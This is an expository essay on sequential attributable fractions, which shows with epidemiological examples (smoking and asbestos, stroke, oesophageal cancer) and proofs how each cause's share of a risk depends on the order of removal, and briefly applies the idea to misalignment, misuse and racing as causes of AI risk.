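# Sequential attributable fractions: why each cause's share of a risk depends on the order of removal

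## Attributable fractions and what it means to remove a cause

Most harms have more than one cause. A person who has a stroke may have smoked, eaten badly and lived with high blood pressure for years, and a health ministry may want to know what share of the country's strokes to attribute to each. People ask the same question about catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence. One way to answer it is to imagine removing the causes one at a time. The drop in risk after each removal, as a share of the original risk, is that cause's sequential attributable fraction. This fraction can depend on the order of removal because causes often work together, so removing one also prevents harm that another helped cause. The cause removed first gets the credit for that shared harm, which leaves less to attribute to the later ones.

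Epidemiologists worked out the arithmetic, and they began with one cause at a time. The population attributable fraction is the proportion by which a risk would fall if one cause were absent and nobody intervened on anything else. Write P(Y) for the probability of the harm Y in the population as it is. Then:

population attributable fraction = [P(Y) − P(Y with the cause absent)] / P(Y)

Ferguson and O'Connell (2024), in *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, illustrate the idea with an imaginary Ireland that is almost identical to the real one, except that nobody smokes. An estimate of 12% for smoking and heart failure means that 12% of the real country's heart failure cases would not occur in the imaginary one. Mansournia and Altman (2018), in *Population attributable fraction*, take an example with a larger fraction from Richard Doll's early work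 on lung cancer deaths in England and Wales. There were 11,189 deaths, and 1,875 would have been expected if nobody had smoked, so the fraction attributable to smoking was 83%.

Often a researcher knows only how common a cause is and how strongly it raises the risk. Let p be the proportion of people exposed to the cause, and let RR be the relative risk, meaning the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among everyone else. If exposed and unexposed people are otherwise alike, the definition becomes:

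population attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)]

If 300 of 1,000 people are exposed to something that triples a 5% risk, the exposed group has 45 cases and the other 700 people have 35, for a total of 80. Without the exposure there would be 50, so the attributable fraction is 30/80, or 37.5%. The formula gives the same result, since 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and 0.6/1.6 = 37.5%. If instead only 60 people are exposed but the exposure multiplies their risk by eleven, there are still 80 cases with the exposure and 50 without it. Eide (2008), in *Attributable fractions used for partitioning risk and evaluating disease prevention*, makes the general point that a common exposure with a moderate effect can matter as much to a population as a rare one with a drastic effect.

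### From Levin to Miettinen

Morton Levin introduced the formula with p and RR in a 1953 paper on lung cancer. Miettinen (1974), in *Proportion of disease caused or prevented by a given exposure*, remarked that epidemiologists had "rather inexplicably" paid the measure little attention, and sought to correct it for confounding, which arises when a third factor influences both who is exposed and who falls ill. His method uses the proportion of cases who were exposed, rather than the proportion of the whole population, and multiplies it by (RR − 1)/RR, the part of an exposed person's risk that the exposure accounts for.

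*Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical population in which 45% of people have hypertension. Hypertension multiplies the risk of a disease by 1.5 among both active and inactive people. Inactivity also raises the risk, and inactive people are more likely to have hypertension. In this population, 15% of people have the disease and 12% would have it without hypertension, so the true attributable fraction is 20%. Levin's formula gives 18.4% because it assumes that people with hypertension would otherwise have the same risk as everybody else, when more of them are inactive. Miettinen's formula multiplies the share of cases with hypertension (60%) by the fraction of their risk due to it (1/3), which gives the correct 20%.

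That is a modest error, but it has persisted. The Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates fractions country by country, uses Levin's formula, partly because published figures for exposure are easier to find for whole populations than for cases. In August 2026, Talbot, Mésidor and colleagues were still warning, in *Estimation of attributable fractions for time-to-event outcomes*, that even with an adjusted relative risk, Levin's formula is valid only when there is no confounding or the exposure has no effect.

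Miettinen's formula does not show that a correlation is causal. Miettinen applied it to a study of coffee and heart attacks and, after adjusting for age, sex and earlier heart attacks, attributed 35% of all cases to coffee drinking. But if other confounding remained, Miettinen added, 35% would be the fraction *related* to coffee drinking, not the fraction attributable to it. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, warn against defining the fraction by comparing everyone with the lowest-risk exposure group without requiring the exposure to have a causal effect. Under that definition, one could end up computing the share of heart disease attributable to visiting the doctor.

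### What "removed" means

When epidemiologists speak of removing a cause, they mean a hypothetical population in which it was always absent, not one in which it is eliminated today. Ferguson and colleagues therefore call the word "eliminate" convenient but slightly misleading. If a perfectly enforced smoking ban began tomorrow, some people who had already smoked for decades would still develop lung cancer. Doll's 83% is a comparison with a country where nobody had ever smoked, so no ban could have achieved it at once. Real programmes also leave some people smoking. For that situation, Mansournia and Altman point to the generalised impact fraction, which compares the present level of exposure with a lower one instead of with none.

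The reference level of a cause is the value that counts as its absence. For smoking, the natural choice is never having smoked. Blood pressure has no natural zero, so Miettinen had to choose a diastolic range of 75–84 mm Hg more or less arbitrarily, and warned that the resulting fraction describes a comparison with that range, not with everyone whose pressure is below 85. A reference level is even harder to choose for body mass index, because nobody can have an index of zero and a very low one is itself dangerous.

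The definition of the risk factor can greatly change the attributable fraction. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, gives an extreme example. If being over fifteen counts as the risk factor for breast cancer, the fraction is 100%, but we learn nothing about breast cancer from it.

Levine's more serious complaint is that the fraction has no clear meaning as a quantity of preventable disease until someone specifies the intervention. Obesity could fall because people ate better and moved more, or because of mass liposuction, and the two would not save the same number of lives, so there is no single number of "deaths due to obesity". This is a good objection to reading a fraction as a prediction of what a policy would achieve. To some extent, it also applies to the fraction as a bare comparison between two populations. Ferguson and O'Connell's first condition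 for estimating a fraction at all is an unambiguous definition of the outcome under removal, and "nobody is obese" may be too vague to supply one.

Researchers also disagree about whether removing an exposure changes other risk factors. Mansournia and Altman assume that it doesn't, but concede that this may be false, since people who do not smoke may also drink less. Ferguson and colleagues drop the assumption, so if a better diet lowers blood pressure, the strokes this prevents count towards diet. Like theirs, the definition given at the start involves intervening only on the exposure, but allows other risk factors to change in response.

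### Why the fractions of single causes need not add up

The joint attributable fraction extends the same comparison to a set of causes. It is the proportion by which the risk would fall if the whole set were absent:

joint attributable fraction = [P(Y) − P(Y with every cause in the set absent)] / P(Y)

Eide cites an Italian study of diet and breast cancer. Raising everyone's beta-carotene intake to a set minimum might have avoided 15.0% of cases, and raising vitamin E intake as well might have avoided 21.5% in total.

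It is tempting to suppose that one could get the joint fraction by working out each cause's own fraction and adding them up. A study of astrocytoma, a brain tumour, in children shows what can go wrong. Coughlin, Nass and colleagues (1991), in *Regression methods for estimating attributable risk in population-based case-control studies*, examined several ways of estimating fractions from the same data, and Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, report the figures for two risk factors, the child's birthweight and the mother's consumption of processed lunchmeat. A logistic model, in which each factor multiplies the odds of disease, gave these results:

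| Cause removed | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|
| Birthweight, adjusted for lunchmeat | .558 |
| Processed lunchmeat, adjusted for birthweight | .521 |
| Sum of the two | 1.079 |
| Both together (joint fraction) | .791 |

So the two fractions add up to more than the joint fraction, and even to more than 100% of the cases. Mason and Tu cite Rowe and colleagues' explanation that a person with two risk factors may have a disease that could have been prevented in more than one way. If a tumour develops only when both factors are present, removing either would have prevented it, so the case counts toward both fractions. Taken at face value, the figures imply that at least 28.8% of the cases (1.079 minus .791) could have been prevented by removing either factor alone, provided that removing both prevents every case that removing one would.

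Adjustment does not help. It prevents tumours due to birthweight alone from being attributed to lunchmeat, but a tumour that required both causes is still due to both.

Still, there is some reason to doubt the 28.8%. Miettinen showed that when two causes occur independently, and removing one cuts the risk by the same proportion whether or not the other is present, the joint fraction is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the separate fractions. With .558 and .521, this gives .788, almost exactly the .791 that the study found. A model that multiplies odds will produce something close to this pattern for a rare disease, whatever the biology. Coughlin and colleagues also fitted an additive model, in which each factor adds its own amount of risk regardless of the other, and there the separate fractions did sum to the joint one. Both models fitted the data well, so we can't learn from the study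 how many of these children had tumours that removing either cause alone would have prevented, because the answer depends heavily on how one assumes the causes act together.

The arithmetical point needs no data. Suppose that every explosion in a certain kind of building requires a gas leak and a spark. Remove the leaks and there are no explosions; remove the sparks and there are none either. Each cause has a fraction of 100%, the sum is 200%, and the joint fraction is 100%. The sum can also fall short. If every building that explodes has two leaks, either of them enough on its own, then removing one leak prevents nothing. Both fractions are zero, and the joint fraction is still 100%. (A leak with a fraction of zero may even be the one that blew up the building. Levine cites work by Greenland and Robins on this gap, which concludes that attributable fractions will usually understate how much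 disease an exposure had a hand in causing.)

Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes a continuing debate over totals above 100%, which some authors accept because several factors can contribute to one disease. Levine goes further and sides with the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who held that dividing up causation between forces that act together is meaningless. Kempthorne seems right that nothing in the exploding building makes the leak responsible for 50% and the spark for the other 50%. But each can have an attributable fraction of 100%, because the two figures answer separate questions about what would happen if that cause alone were removed. If someone needs shares of a single total, for example to divide a budget or damages in a lawsuit, they need a rule for assigning the cases that removing either cause would have prevented.

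### Misalignment, misuse and racing

Three causes come up often in discussions of AI risk. Misalignment means AI systems pursuing aims that their developers and users did not intend. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. Racing means competition between AI developers or states that leads them to cut back on safety.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, separate misalignment from misuse by where the harm originates. Harm from misuse comes from human intent, even when the system works exactly as designed, while harm from misalignment comes from the system's own behaviour, even when the people involved mean well. Racing fits neither category. A laboratory that skips a safety test to beat a competitor has not yet hurt anyone, but it has made it more likely that a misaligned system goes unnoticed or that a dangerous one reaches someone who wants to abuse it. Grey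 and Segerie therefore class race dynamics as a "risk amplifier", which makes other risks more likely and more severe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work, raises catastrophic risks because it puts being first ahead of reducing risk.

Some papers sort the causes differently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists competitive deployment as a separate pathway to catastrophe that interacts with misalignment and harmful use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) concentrates on misuse and misalignment and sets aside structural risks, a large category in which each risk often needs its own approach.

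This distinction changes the attributable fractions. Suppose that a race doubles a risk that otherwise comes entirely from misalignment and misuse. Racing then has a fraction of 50%, while misalignment and misuse have a joint fraction of 100%, since without them a race has nothing to amplify. If a race can also cause a catastrophe by itself, some risk remains when the other two are removed, and their joint fraction is below 100%.

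The difficulties about removal also apply to the three causes. The reference level for racing should be that developers don't cut back on safety to compete, since they might still compete without doing so. A treaty could bring this about, and so could one developer being so far ahead that it had no reason to hurry, but the opportunities for misuse would probably differ between the two cases. Removing misalignment also has side effects if *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) is right that aligning AI may make it easier to misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a malicious user too, and the risk from any extra misuse would have to be subtracted from misalignment's fraction.

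## How removing causes one at a time gives each a share

In 1995 Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller proposed dividing a joint fraction into shares by removing the causes one at a time. If removing either of two causes would have prevented a case, it counts toward the share of the cause removed first. If only removing both would have prevented it, as in the building with two gas leaks, it counts toward the share of the cause removed last.

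In one of Mason and Tu's examples, on chronic cough, removing smoking would prevent 41.2% of cases, and removing both smoking and dust at work would prevent 51.2%. If smoking is removed first, its share is 41.2% and dust's share is the remaining 10.0%.

### The definition

Ferguson and colleagues define the sequential attributable fraction, or SAF, in causal terms, which in slightly simpler notation come to this:

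SAF(j | S) = [P(Y with S absent) − P(Y with S and j absent)] / P(Y)

Here j is the cause whose share we want, and S is the set of causes already removed. The bar means "given". P(Y) is the present risk, P(Y with S absent) is the risk with every cause in S at its reference level, and P(Y with S and j absent) is the risk with j at its reference level too.

When S is empty, the formula reduces to the ordinary population attributable fraction, so the first cause removed always gets the fraction it would have on its own. The share of a later cause j is the joint fraction for S and j together minus the joint fraction for S. Dust's share, for example, was 51.2% − 41.2%.

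The denominator at every step is the original risk, because only fractions of the original total will add up. Dust's share is therefore 10.0% of the original coughs, not 17% of those that remain without smoking. Readers also need to know S to interpret a sequential fraction. *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors* (2022) warns against interpreting it like an ordinary attributable fraction, since one exposure can have several sequential values.

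### The procedure

1. List the causes, fix a reference level for each, and choose a removal order.
2. Set the first cause to its reference level for everybody and recompute the risk.
3. Record the drop, divided by the original risk. This is the first cause's share.
4. Keep that cause absent, set the next one to its reference level, and recompute the risk again.
5. Record the further drop, again divided by the original risk, and continue until no causes are left.

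The hard part is recomputing the risk. Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009), in *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, show one way to do it with data on 2,217 Americans aged 40 and over, of whom 279 had cardiovascular disease. They fitted a logistic model that predicts each person's probability of disease from seven risk factors. To remove smoking, they recoded everybody as a non-smoker and added up the new predicted probabilities, which gave the number of cases to expect without smoking. To remove a second factor, they left smoking at zero and recoded that one as well. (This leaves the other factors as they were, even if removing smoking would really have changed some of them.)

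One calculation removed seven causes in an order that began with age and ended with diabetes, and a second reversed that order. The share for age of 60 or over was 54.0% when it was removed first and 13.3% when it was removed last. Smoking's share was 3.9% in one order and 20.8% in the other, and the share for diabetes was 1.3% and 11.0%. The seven shares added up to 90.3% both times.

The arithmetic works just as well for causes that no policy could remove, such as old age. Benichou (2007), in *Biostatistics and epidemiology*, says the practical use of sequential fractions is in planning programmes that tackle one exposure after another. A very small share for an exposure late in the order suggests that there is little point in tackling it after the earlier ones.

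### Why the total is the same in every order

The matching 90.3% was no coincidence. Take three causes in any order, and write R0 for the original risk, R1 for the risk once the first cause is absent, R2 for the risk once the first two are absent, and R3 for the risk once all three are. The drops add up to:

(R0 − R1) + (R1 − R2) + (R2 − R3) = R0 − R3

R1 and R2 each appear once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so they cancel. Dividing the remainder, R0 − R3, by R0 gives the joint attributable fraction of the three causes. A different order would change R1 and R2, but they would still cancel. R0, the risk in the population as it is, and R3, the risk with none of the causes, don't depend on the order. With more causes, the extra middle terms cancel in the same way.

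The proof does not require every removal to lower the risk. If aligning AI made misuse so much easier that the total risk rose at that step, misalignment would get a negative share, the other causes' shares would be correspondingly larger, and the shares would still add up to the same total.

The method requires every order of removal to end in the same population. Ferguson and colleagues point out that this follows from the definitions and needs no further assumption, because "absent" means that the causes never existed. In real programmes, the order may change the result. A country that ended smoking this decade and asbestos use the next would not have the same cancers as one that did the reverse, because its people would have been exposed to each during different years.

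### Smoking and asbestos

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, ask how to divide responsibility for lung cancer in a worker who both smoked and was around asbestos. They take four risks of lung cancer from a 1986 paper by Hilt and colleagues:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 0.12% | 0.67% |
| Smoker | 0.95% | 4.51% |

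Imagine 10,000 workers with both exposures. At a risk of 4.51%, 451 of them get lung cancer.

Suppose we remove smoking first. The workers are now non-smokers exposed to asbestos, whose risk is 0.67%, so 67 of them get cancer. That is 384 fewer cases, so smoking's share is 384/451, or 85.1%. If we then remove asbestos too, the risk falls to 0.12% and 12 workers get cancer. That is another 55 fewer cases, so asbestos's share is 55/451, or 12.2%.

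If we instead remove asbestos first, the workers become smokers with no asbestos exposure, and 95 of them get cancer. Asbestos's share is the drop of 356 cases, or 78.9%. Removing smoking next lowers the number from 95 to 12, so smoking's share is 83 cases, or 18.4%.

| Removal order | Smoking | Asbestos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, then asbestos | 85.1% | 12.2% | 97.3% |
| Asbestos, then smoking | 18.4% | 78.9% | 97.3% |

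Both orders account for 439 of the 451 cancers. The other 12, or 2.7%, are background risk, the cancers these workers would have had with neither exposure. Luo and colleagues suggest that genetic susceptibility and unmeasured factors could explain them.

Whichever exposure is removed first is credited with the same 301 cancers, two thirds of the total, and this accounts for the whole difference between the orders. If a worker sued an employer over the asbestos, it would matter a great deal whether the court heard 78.9% or 12.2%, yet both figures are correct. The 78.9% compares these workers with smokers who were never near asbestos. The 12.2% is the further reduction from removing asbestos if none of them had ever smoked. The four risks don't determine which comparison to use, so Luo and colleagues need a separate rule about responsibility to get a single answer.

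The shares also depend on how accurate the four risks are. *Previous asbestos exposure and smoking habits in the county of Telemark, Norway* (1986), the source of the data, describes a survey answered by 21,453 men aged 40 and over and forecasts about 270 lung cancers among them over the following ten years. A survey at one point in time cannot measure how often new cancers occur, so the four risks are presumably projections too. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, give slightly different values for two of the risks, 0.11% and 4.50%, but using these values changes no share by more than 0.3 percentage points.

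Confounding could cause a larger error. The calculation treats the 0.67% risk of non-smokers with asbestos exposure as the risk the smokers would have had if they had never smoked. If the smokers tended to have dustier jobs, their risk without smoking would have been higher than 0.67%, and 85.1% would be too much to attribute to smoking. Luo and colleagues assume that there is no such confounding and that neither exposure affects the other.

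### From exposed workers to a whole population

All the workers in this example have both exposures. *Average Attributable Fractions* (Eide and Heuch, 2006) extended the 1995 method to cases like this, where the fractions describe only exposed people. In a whole population, many people have one cause or neither, and the risk at each step is an average over everyone.

Benichou gives an invented example with two exposures, each of which multiplies the risk of disease by nine. A quarter of people have both exposures, a quarter have only the first, a quarter have only the second, and a quarter have neither. Their risks are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, which average 25%. Without one of the exposures, half the population would have a risk of 9% and half a risk of 1%, averaging 5%. Without either, everyone's risk would be 1%. So whichever exposure is removed first gets a share of (25 − 5)/25, or 80%, and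 the other gets (5 − 1)/25, or 16%. Among people with both exposures, the risk would fall from 81% to 9% to 1%, and the shares would be 88.9% and 9.9%.

Benichou's other example uses real data from a study of 200 people with cancer of the oesophagus and 775 without it in the French district of Ille-et-Vilaine. The reference levels are less than 40 grams of alcohol and less than 10 grams of tobacco a day. If heavier drinking is removed first, its share is 70.9% and smoking's is 15.3%. If smoking is removed first, its share is 32.4% and drinking's is 53.8%. In both orders, the total is 86.2% and drinking has the larger share.

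These figures exaggerate how much the order matters. The 32.4% is a crude fraction, which compares smokers with everybody else and ignores that the smokers in the study also drank more, so it attributes some of alcohol's effect to smoking. The counts that Benichou reports allow a correction, if the odds of being a case stand in for the risk of disease. Changing only people's smoking, and leaving their drinking as it was, reduces the 200 cases to 151. Changing only their drinking reduces them to 65, and changing both reduces them to 28. Smoking then accounts for 49 cases if it is changed first and 37 if it is changed second, while drinking accounts for 135 or 123. The total is still 86%, but each share now differs by 6 percentage points between the orders, compared with 17 before the adjustment.

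### How many risks one needs to know

K causes can be removed in K × (K − 1) × … × 1 orders, written K!, because any of the K can go first, any of the remaining K − 1 can go second, and so on. Ten causes can be removed in 3,628,800 orders. Each cause has a share in every order, so there seem at first to be more than 36 million shares to work out.

Nearly all of these are repeats. A cause's share depends on which causes were removed before it but not on the order in which they were removed, as Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016) explain in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals for cohort and case-control studies*. Ferguson and O'Connell simulated data to resemble a large study of stroke. In these data, removing smoking alone prevents 11.3% of strokes, removing high blood pressure alone prevents 26.9%, and removing both prevents 37.5%. Removing diabetes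 after that prevents another 2.3%. If smoking is removed first and blood pressure second, the shares are 11.3% for smoking, 26.2% for blood pressure and 2.3% for diabetes. If blood pressure is removed first and smoking second, they get 26.9% and 10.6%, but diabetes still gets 2.3%, because the population without the other two is the same either way.

It is therefore enough to know the risk for each possible set of absent causes. Each cause is either absent or left alone, so there are 2^K such sets. For three causes A, B and C, the eight risks are those with:

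- nothing removed
- A, B or C removed
- A and B, A and C, or B and C removed
- all three removed

The order A, B, C uses four risks: the risk with nothing removed, then without A, without A and B, and without all three. The order B, A, C uses the same four, except that the risk without B replaces the risk without A. The six orders give 18 shares, but at most 12 different values, because a cause's share depends only on which causes were removed before it, and each cause has four such sets.

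| Causes | Orders (K!) | Risks needed (2^K) | Shares that can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 1,024 | 5,120 |

Ten causes require 1,023 hypothetical risks, because one of the 1,024 risks is the present one. Ferguson and O'Connell consider this quite feasible for up to about ten causes. The number of risks doubles with each added cause, so for more than that they suggest using a random sample of orders.

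The subtraction is easy, but it requires a risk for each combination of causes. The seven factors in the cardiovascular study can occur in 128 combinations, and the study had 279 cases, or about two per combination. Many of the risks therefore had to be estimated with a logistic model, which relies on an assumption about how the factors combine. Misalignment, misuse and racing require only eight risks, but there are no past AI catastrophes to estimate them from, so all eight have to come from a model or from someone's judgement.

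## When the order matters and by how much

Changing the order of removal changed the shares attributed to smoking and asbestos by two thirds of all the cancers each. In the simulated stroke data, it changed the shares attributed to smoking and high blood pressure by less than one percentage point. Both results follow from a short formula that uses only four risks.

### The gap between first and last place

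Take two causes, A and B. Write R11 for the risk with both present, R10 for the risk with only A, R01 for the risk with only B, and R00 for the risk with neither. If we remove A first, the risk falls from R11 to R01. If we remove A last, B has already gone, and the risk falls from R10 to R00. So A's share is:

- in first place, (R11 − R01) / R11
- in last place, (R10 − R00) / R11

Subtracting the second from the first gives the gap:

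gap = (R11 − R10 − R01 + R00) / R11

B's share is (R11 − R10)/R11 when it is removed first and (R01 − R00)/R11 when it is removed last. The difference between these must be the same as for A. The two shares add up to the same total in both orders, so B gains whatever A loses when A moves from first to last.

For the smoking and asbestos risks, the gap is (4.51 − 0.95 − 0.67 + 0.12)/4.51, or 66.7 percentage points. Each cause's share is smaller by that amount when the cause is removed last instead of first.

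*A Tutorial on Interaction* calls the top line of the formula additive interaction, the amount by which the effect of both causes together exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Dividing it by R11 gives what epidemiologists call the "attributable proportion", the part of the risk among people with both exposures that is due to the interaction. A study that reports this figure therefore also reports how much the order matters, but few studies do. The tutorial cites a 2009 review of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals, in which 61% of the studies looked for interactions of some kind and only one study gave an additive measure.

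The gap also equals the sum of the two separate fractions minus the joint fraction. For the childhood brain tumours, it is 28.8 percentage points under the logistic model and zero under the additive one. Both models fitted the data well, so a researcher could not tell from those data alone whether the order mattered a lot or not at all.

In a whole population, only people with both causes contribute to the gap, because removing a cause from someone who never had it changes nothing. If neither cause affects who has the other, the population's gap equals the gap among people with both causes multiplied by their share of all cases. In Benichou's invented population, people with both exposures have 81% of the cases and the gap among them is 79 points. The product is 64 points, which matches the fall from 80% to 16% in the whole population. Two causes can therefore interact strongly and still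 have shares that barely depend on the order of removal, if few people have both.

### Synergy and redundancy

If the gap is positive, the causes are synergistic, meaning they add more risk together than the sum of what each adds alone, and each cause gets a larger share when it is removed first. If the gap is negative, the causes are redundant, meaning they add less risk together than that sum, and each gets a larger share when it is removed last.

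The reason is easiest to see case by case. Suppose that neither cause ever protects anybody. Some cases then needed both causes, and for others either cause would have been enough. The rest needed A in particular, needed B in particular, or would have happened anyway. The order makes no difference to the rest. Since the cause removed first gets the cases that needed both, and the cause removed last gets those for which either was enough, the formula becomes:

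gap = (cases that needed both − cases for which either was enough) / all cases

Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, give an example with 1,000 people exposed to both asbestos and smoking, 35 of whom get lung cancer. With smoking alone there would be 10 cases, with asbestos alone 5, and with neither 1. If there are no cases that smoking alone and asbestos alone would each have caused, then 21 of the 35 needed both exposures, 9 needed only smoking, 4 needed only asbestos, and 1 would have happened anyway. Removing smoking prevents 30 cases if done first and 9 if done last, while removing asbestos prevents 25 or 4. For each exposure, the difference is the 21 cases that needed both, or 60% of the total.

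The assumption that no case had two sufficient causes is doing some work there. The four risks determine only the difference between the two kinds of case, not how many there are of each. For the Norwegian data, Luo and colleagues calculate that between 66.7% and 78.9% of the cancers in doubly exposed workers needed both exposures, and that for between 0% and 12.2% either was enough. The two figures rise together, so the difference is always 66.7%. (Even without assuming that neither exposure ever protects anyone, a result in *A Tutorial on Interaction* implies that at least 64% of the cancers needed both.)

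A gap of zero therefore does not mean that the causes act separately. Pearce and Greenland imagine a group of two people, one who falls ill if exposed to either cause and one who falls ill only if exposed to both. The risk is 100% with both causes present, 50% with either cause alone, and 0% with neither, so the gap is zero and each cause's share is 50% in either order. But the order still determines which person's illness is attributed to which cause. Removing the first cause prevents illness in the person who needed both, and removing the second prevents it in the person for whom either was enough.

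The gap is largest when every case needs both causes, as with the gas leak and the spark. R10, R01 and R00 are then all zero, and the gap is R11/R11, or 100 points. The cause removed first gets all the credit. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) makes the same point about a method economists use to split differences in pay. It compares this to crediting the pleasure of a cup of instant coffee entirely to the water or entirely to the powder, depending on which we add to the other.

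At the opposite extreme, each cause alone is enough to produce every case, as with the two gas leaks. R10 and R01 then equal R11, R00 is zero, and the gap is −100 points. The whole risk is attributed to whichever leak we repair second. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) has an investment example in which the first factor added to a portfolio accounts for its whole performance and the next adds nothing. Adding factors one at a time gives the same shares as removing them in reverse order, so here too the factor removed last would get all the credit.

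These extremes hold only if removing a cause never raises the risk. Pearce and Greenland recall Miettinen's example of two drugs, one of which makes the blood too acid and the other too alkaline. Either might kill a patient, but a careful combination might be harmless. Suppose 10% of patients die on either drug alone, 2% on both and 1% on neither. The first drug we withdraw gets a share of −400%, because deaths rise from 2% to 10%, and the second gets 450%. The shares still add up to the correct 50%, but neither means much on its own.

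### Two independent hazards

One might expect the order not to matter if the causes have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that a town faces a flood with probability p and an earthquake with probability q. Either would destroy it, and neither makes the other more or less likely. The town survives only if it escapes both, so:

risk = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − pq

Here R10 is p, R01 is q and R00 is zero, so the gap is −pq/(p + q − pq). This is negative, so the two disasters are redundant causes. The term pq is the probability that both disasters strike. When both strike, preventing only one would not save the town, so the credit goes to whichever we remove last.

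| Flood and earthquake | Total risk | Flood first | Flood last | Earthquake first | Earthquake last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 2% | 6.9% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 27.5% | 29.0% |
| 60% and 50% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 75.0% | 25.0% | 62.5% |

The order hardly matters with the small probabilities, but with the large ones it determines which hazard gets the larger share of the risk. Removing the flood first gives the flood 37.5% and the earthquake 62.5%, although the flood is more likely. Removing the earthquake first gives the flood 75%.

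The order of removal still matters when the hazards are independent, but only slightly when the risk is low. The gap between a hazard's shares under the two orders is pq divided by the total risk. Because the total risk is at least as large as either p or q, the gap cannot exceed the smaller of the two. If either hazard has a probability of 2%, changing the order cannot move any share by more than 2 percentage points.

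The effect of order also depends on the length of the period. Pearce and Greenland note that when causes act independently, their hazard rates add up (a hazard rate is the risk per unit of time among those who have escaped so far). Risks over a longer period do not. If two independent hazards each have a 1% chance of striking each year, then over one year each accounts for 49.7% of the combined risk if removed first and 50.3% if removed last. Over a century, each has a 63% chance of striking at least once, and the shares become 26.8% and 73.2%. The gap grows from half a point to 46 points, even though the annual risks stay the same.

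A low risk gives this protection only when each cause can do the harm by itself. *A Tutorial on Interaction* gives a contrasting example, taken from Siemiatycki and Thomas, in which a disease must pass through two independent stages. Each stage normally has a 1% chance. One exposure raises the chance of stage one to 2%, the other raises the chance of stage two to 5%, and neither affects the other's stage. The risk is 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% or 0.05% with one of them, and 0.10% with both. The first exposure's share is 50% if it is removed first and 10% if it is removed last, and the second's is 80% or 40%. Each share therefore changes by 40 points, even though the risk with both exposures is only one in a thousand. These exposures act as independently as the flood and the earthquake do, but the disease needs both stages, while either disaster was enough to harm the town.

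### When no share depends on the order

For two causes, the order makes no difference exactly when R11 − R10 − R01 + R00 is zero. The same idea works for any number of causes. Write R(T) for the risk when only the causes in the set T are present. The risk is additive if each cause i has a fixed amount c(i) such that, for every set T:

R(T) = R(no causes) + the sum of c(i) for all the causes in T

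Every cause has the same share in every order exactly when the risk is additive. The proof has two halves.

1. Suppose the risk is additive. Removing cause i then lowers it by c(i), whichever other causes are already absent. The share of cause i is always c(i) divided by the original risk.
2. Suppose instead that no share depends on the order. For any set of other causes, there is an order in which exactly that set goes before cause i. Removing i must therefore lower the risk by the same amount whatever is already absent, and we can call that amount c(i). Now start with only the causes in T present and remove them one at a time. The risk falls by c(i) at each step and ends at R(no causes), so R(T) must be R(no causes) plus the sum of those amounts. The risk is therefore additive.

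In an example from the tutorial, the risk is 2% with neither exposure, 5% with only exposure A, 7% with only exposure B, and 10% with both. A adds 3 percentage points and B adds 5, whether or not the other is present, so their shares of the 10% risk are 30% and 50% in either order of removal. The remaining 20% is background risk.

An input's share depends on the order only when the model contains interactions among its inputs. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), on the loss forecasts that American banks make for stress tests and for their accounts, traces the dependence to both nonlinearity and interactions, but nonlinearity alone does not produce it. If losses rose with the square of unemployment, and falling house prices added an amount that did not depend on unemployment, the model would be nonlinear but still additive, and each input's share would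 be the same in every order.

Mason and Tu object that the original sequential method assumes the causes don't interact, because it gives later causes whatever is left of the joint fraction. This objection seems mistaken, because the definition uses the risks as they are, and if the causes interact, the shares differ between orders. A statistical model used to estimate the risks may leave out an interaction that exists, but that is a fault in the model.

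### Models without an interaction term

The order of removal can matter even in a model with no interaction term. Without that term, the order makes no difference if the model adds probabilities, but most models of disease add logarithms of risks or of odds.

Suppose that the logarithm of the risk is additive. Each cause then multiplies the risk by a fixed amount, say r for A and s for B, and R11 is r × s × R00. Substituting this into the formula gives:

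gap = (rs − r − s + 1) / rs = (1 − 1/r)(1 − 1/s)

The two factors on the right are the shares that A and B get when each is removed first, so the gap is the product of those shares. Removing an exposure always cuts the risk by the same proportion, but a later removal acts on a smaller risk and so prevents fewer cases. In another of the tutorial's examples, the risk is 2% with neither exposure, 4% with A alone, 5% with B alone and 10% with both. A doubles the risk whether or not B is present, and B multiplies it by 2.5 whether or not A is present. A's share is 50% if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed last, while B's is 60% or 30%. The gap is 30 percentage points for each, which is 50% of 60%.

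A gap of this kind is unavoidable if both causes have an effect, because neither factor is then zero. Any two causes with effects must interact on at least one of the two scales, so "no interaction" means little unless the scale is named. Researchers still routinely make multiplicative assumptions. *Quantifying the fatal and non-fatal burden of disease*, part of the Global Burden of Disease Study 2023, combines the fractions for three measures of poor growth in children using the same rule as Miettinen's, 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), extended to three fractions. If two such fractions were 30% and 20%, the rule would give a joint fraction of 44%, and each cause's share would be 6 percentage points smaller if it were removed last rather than first.

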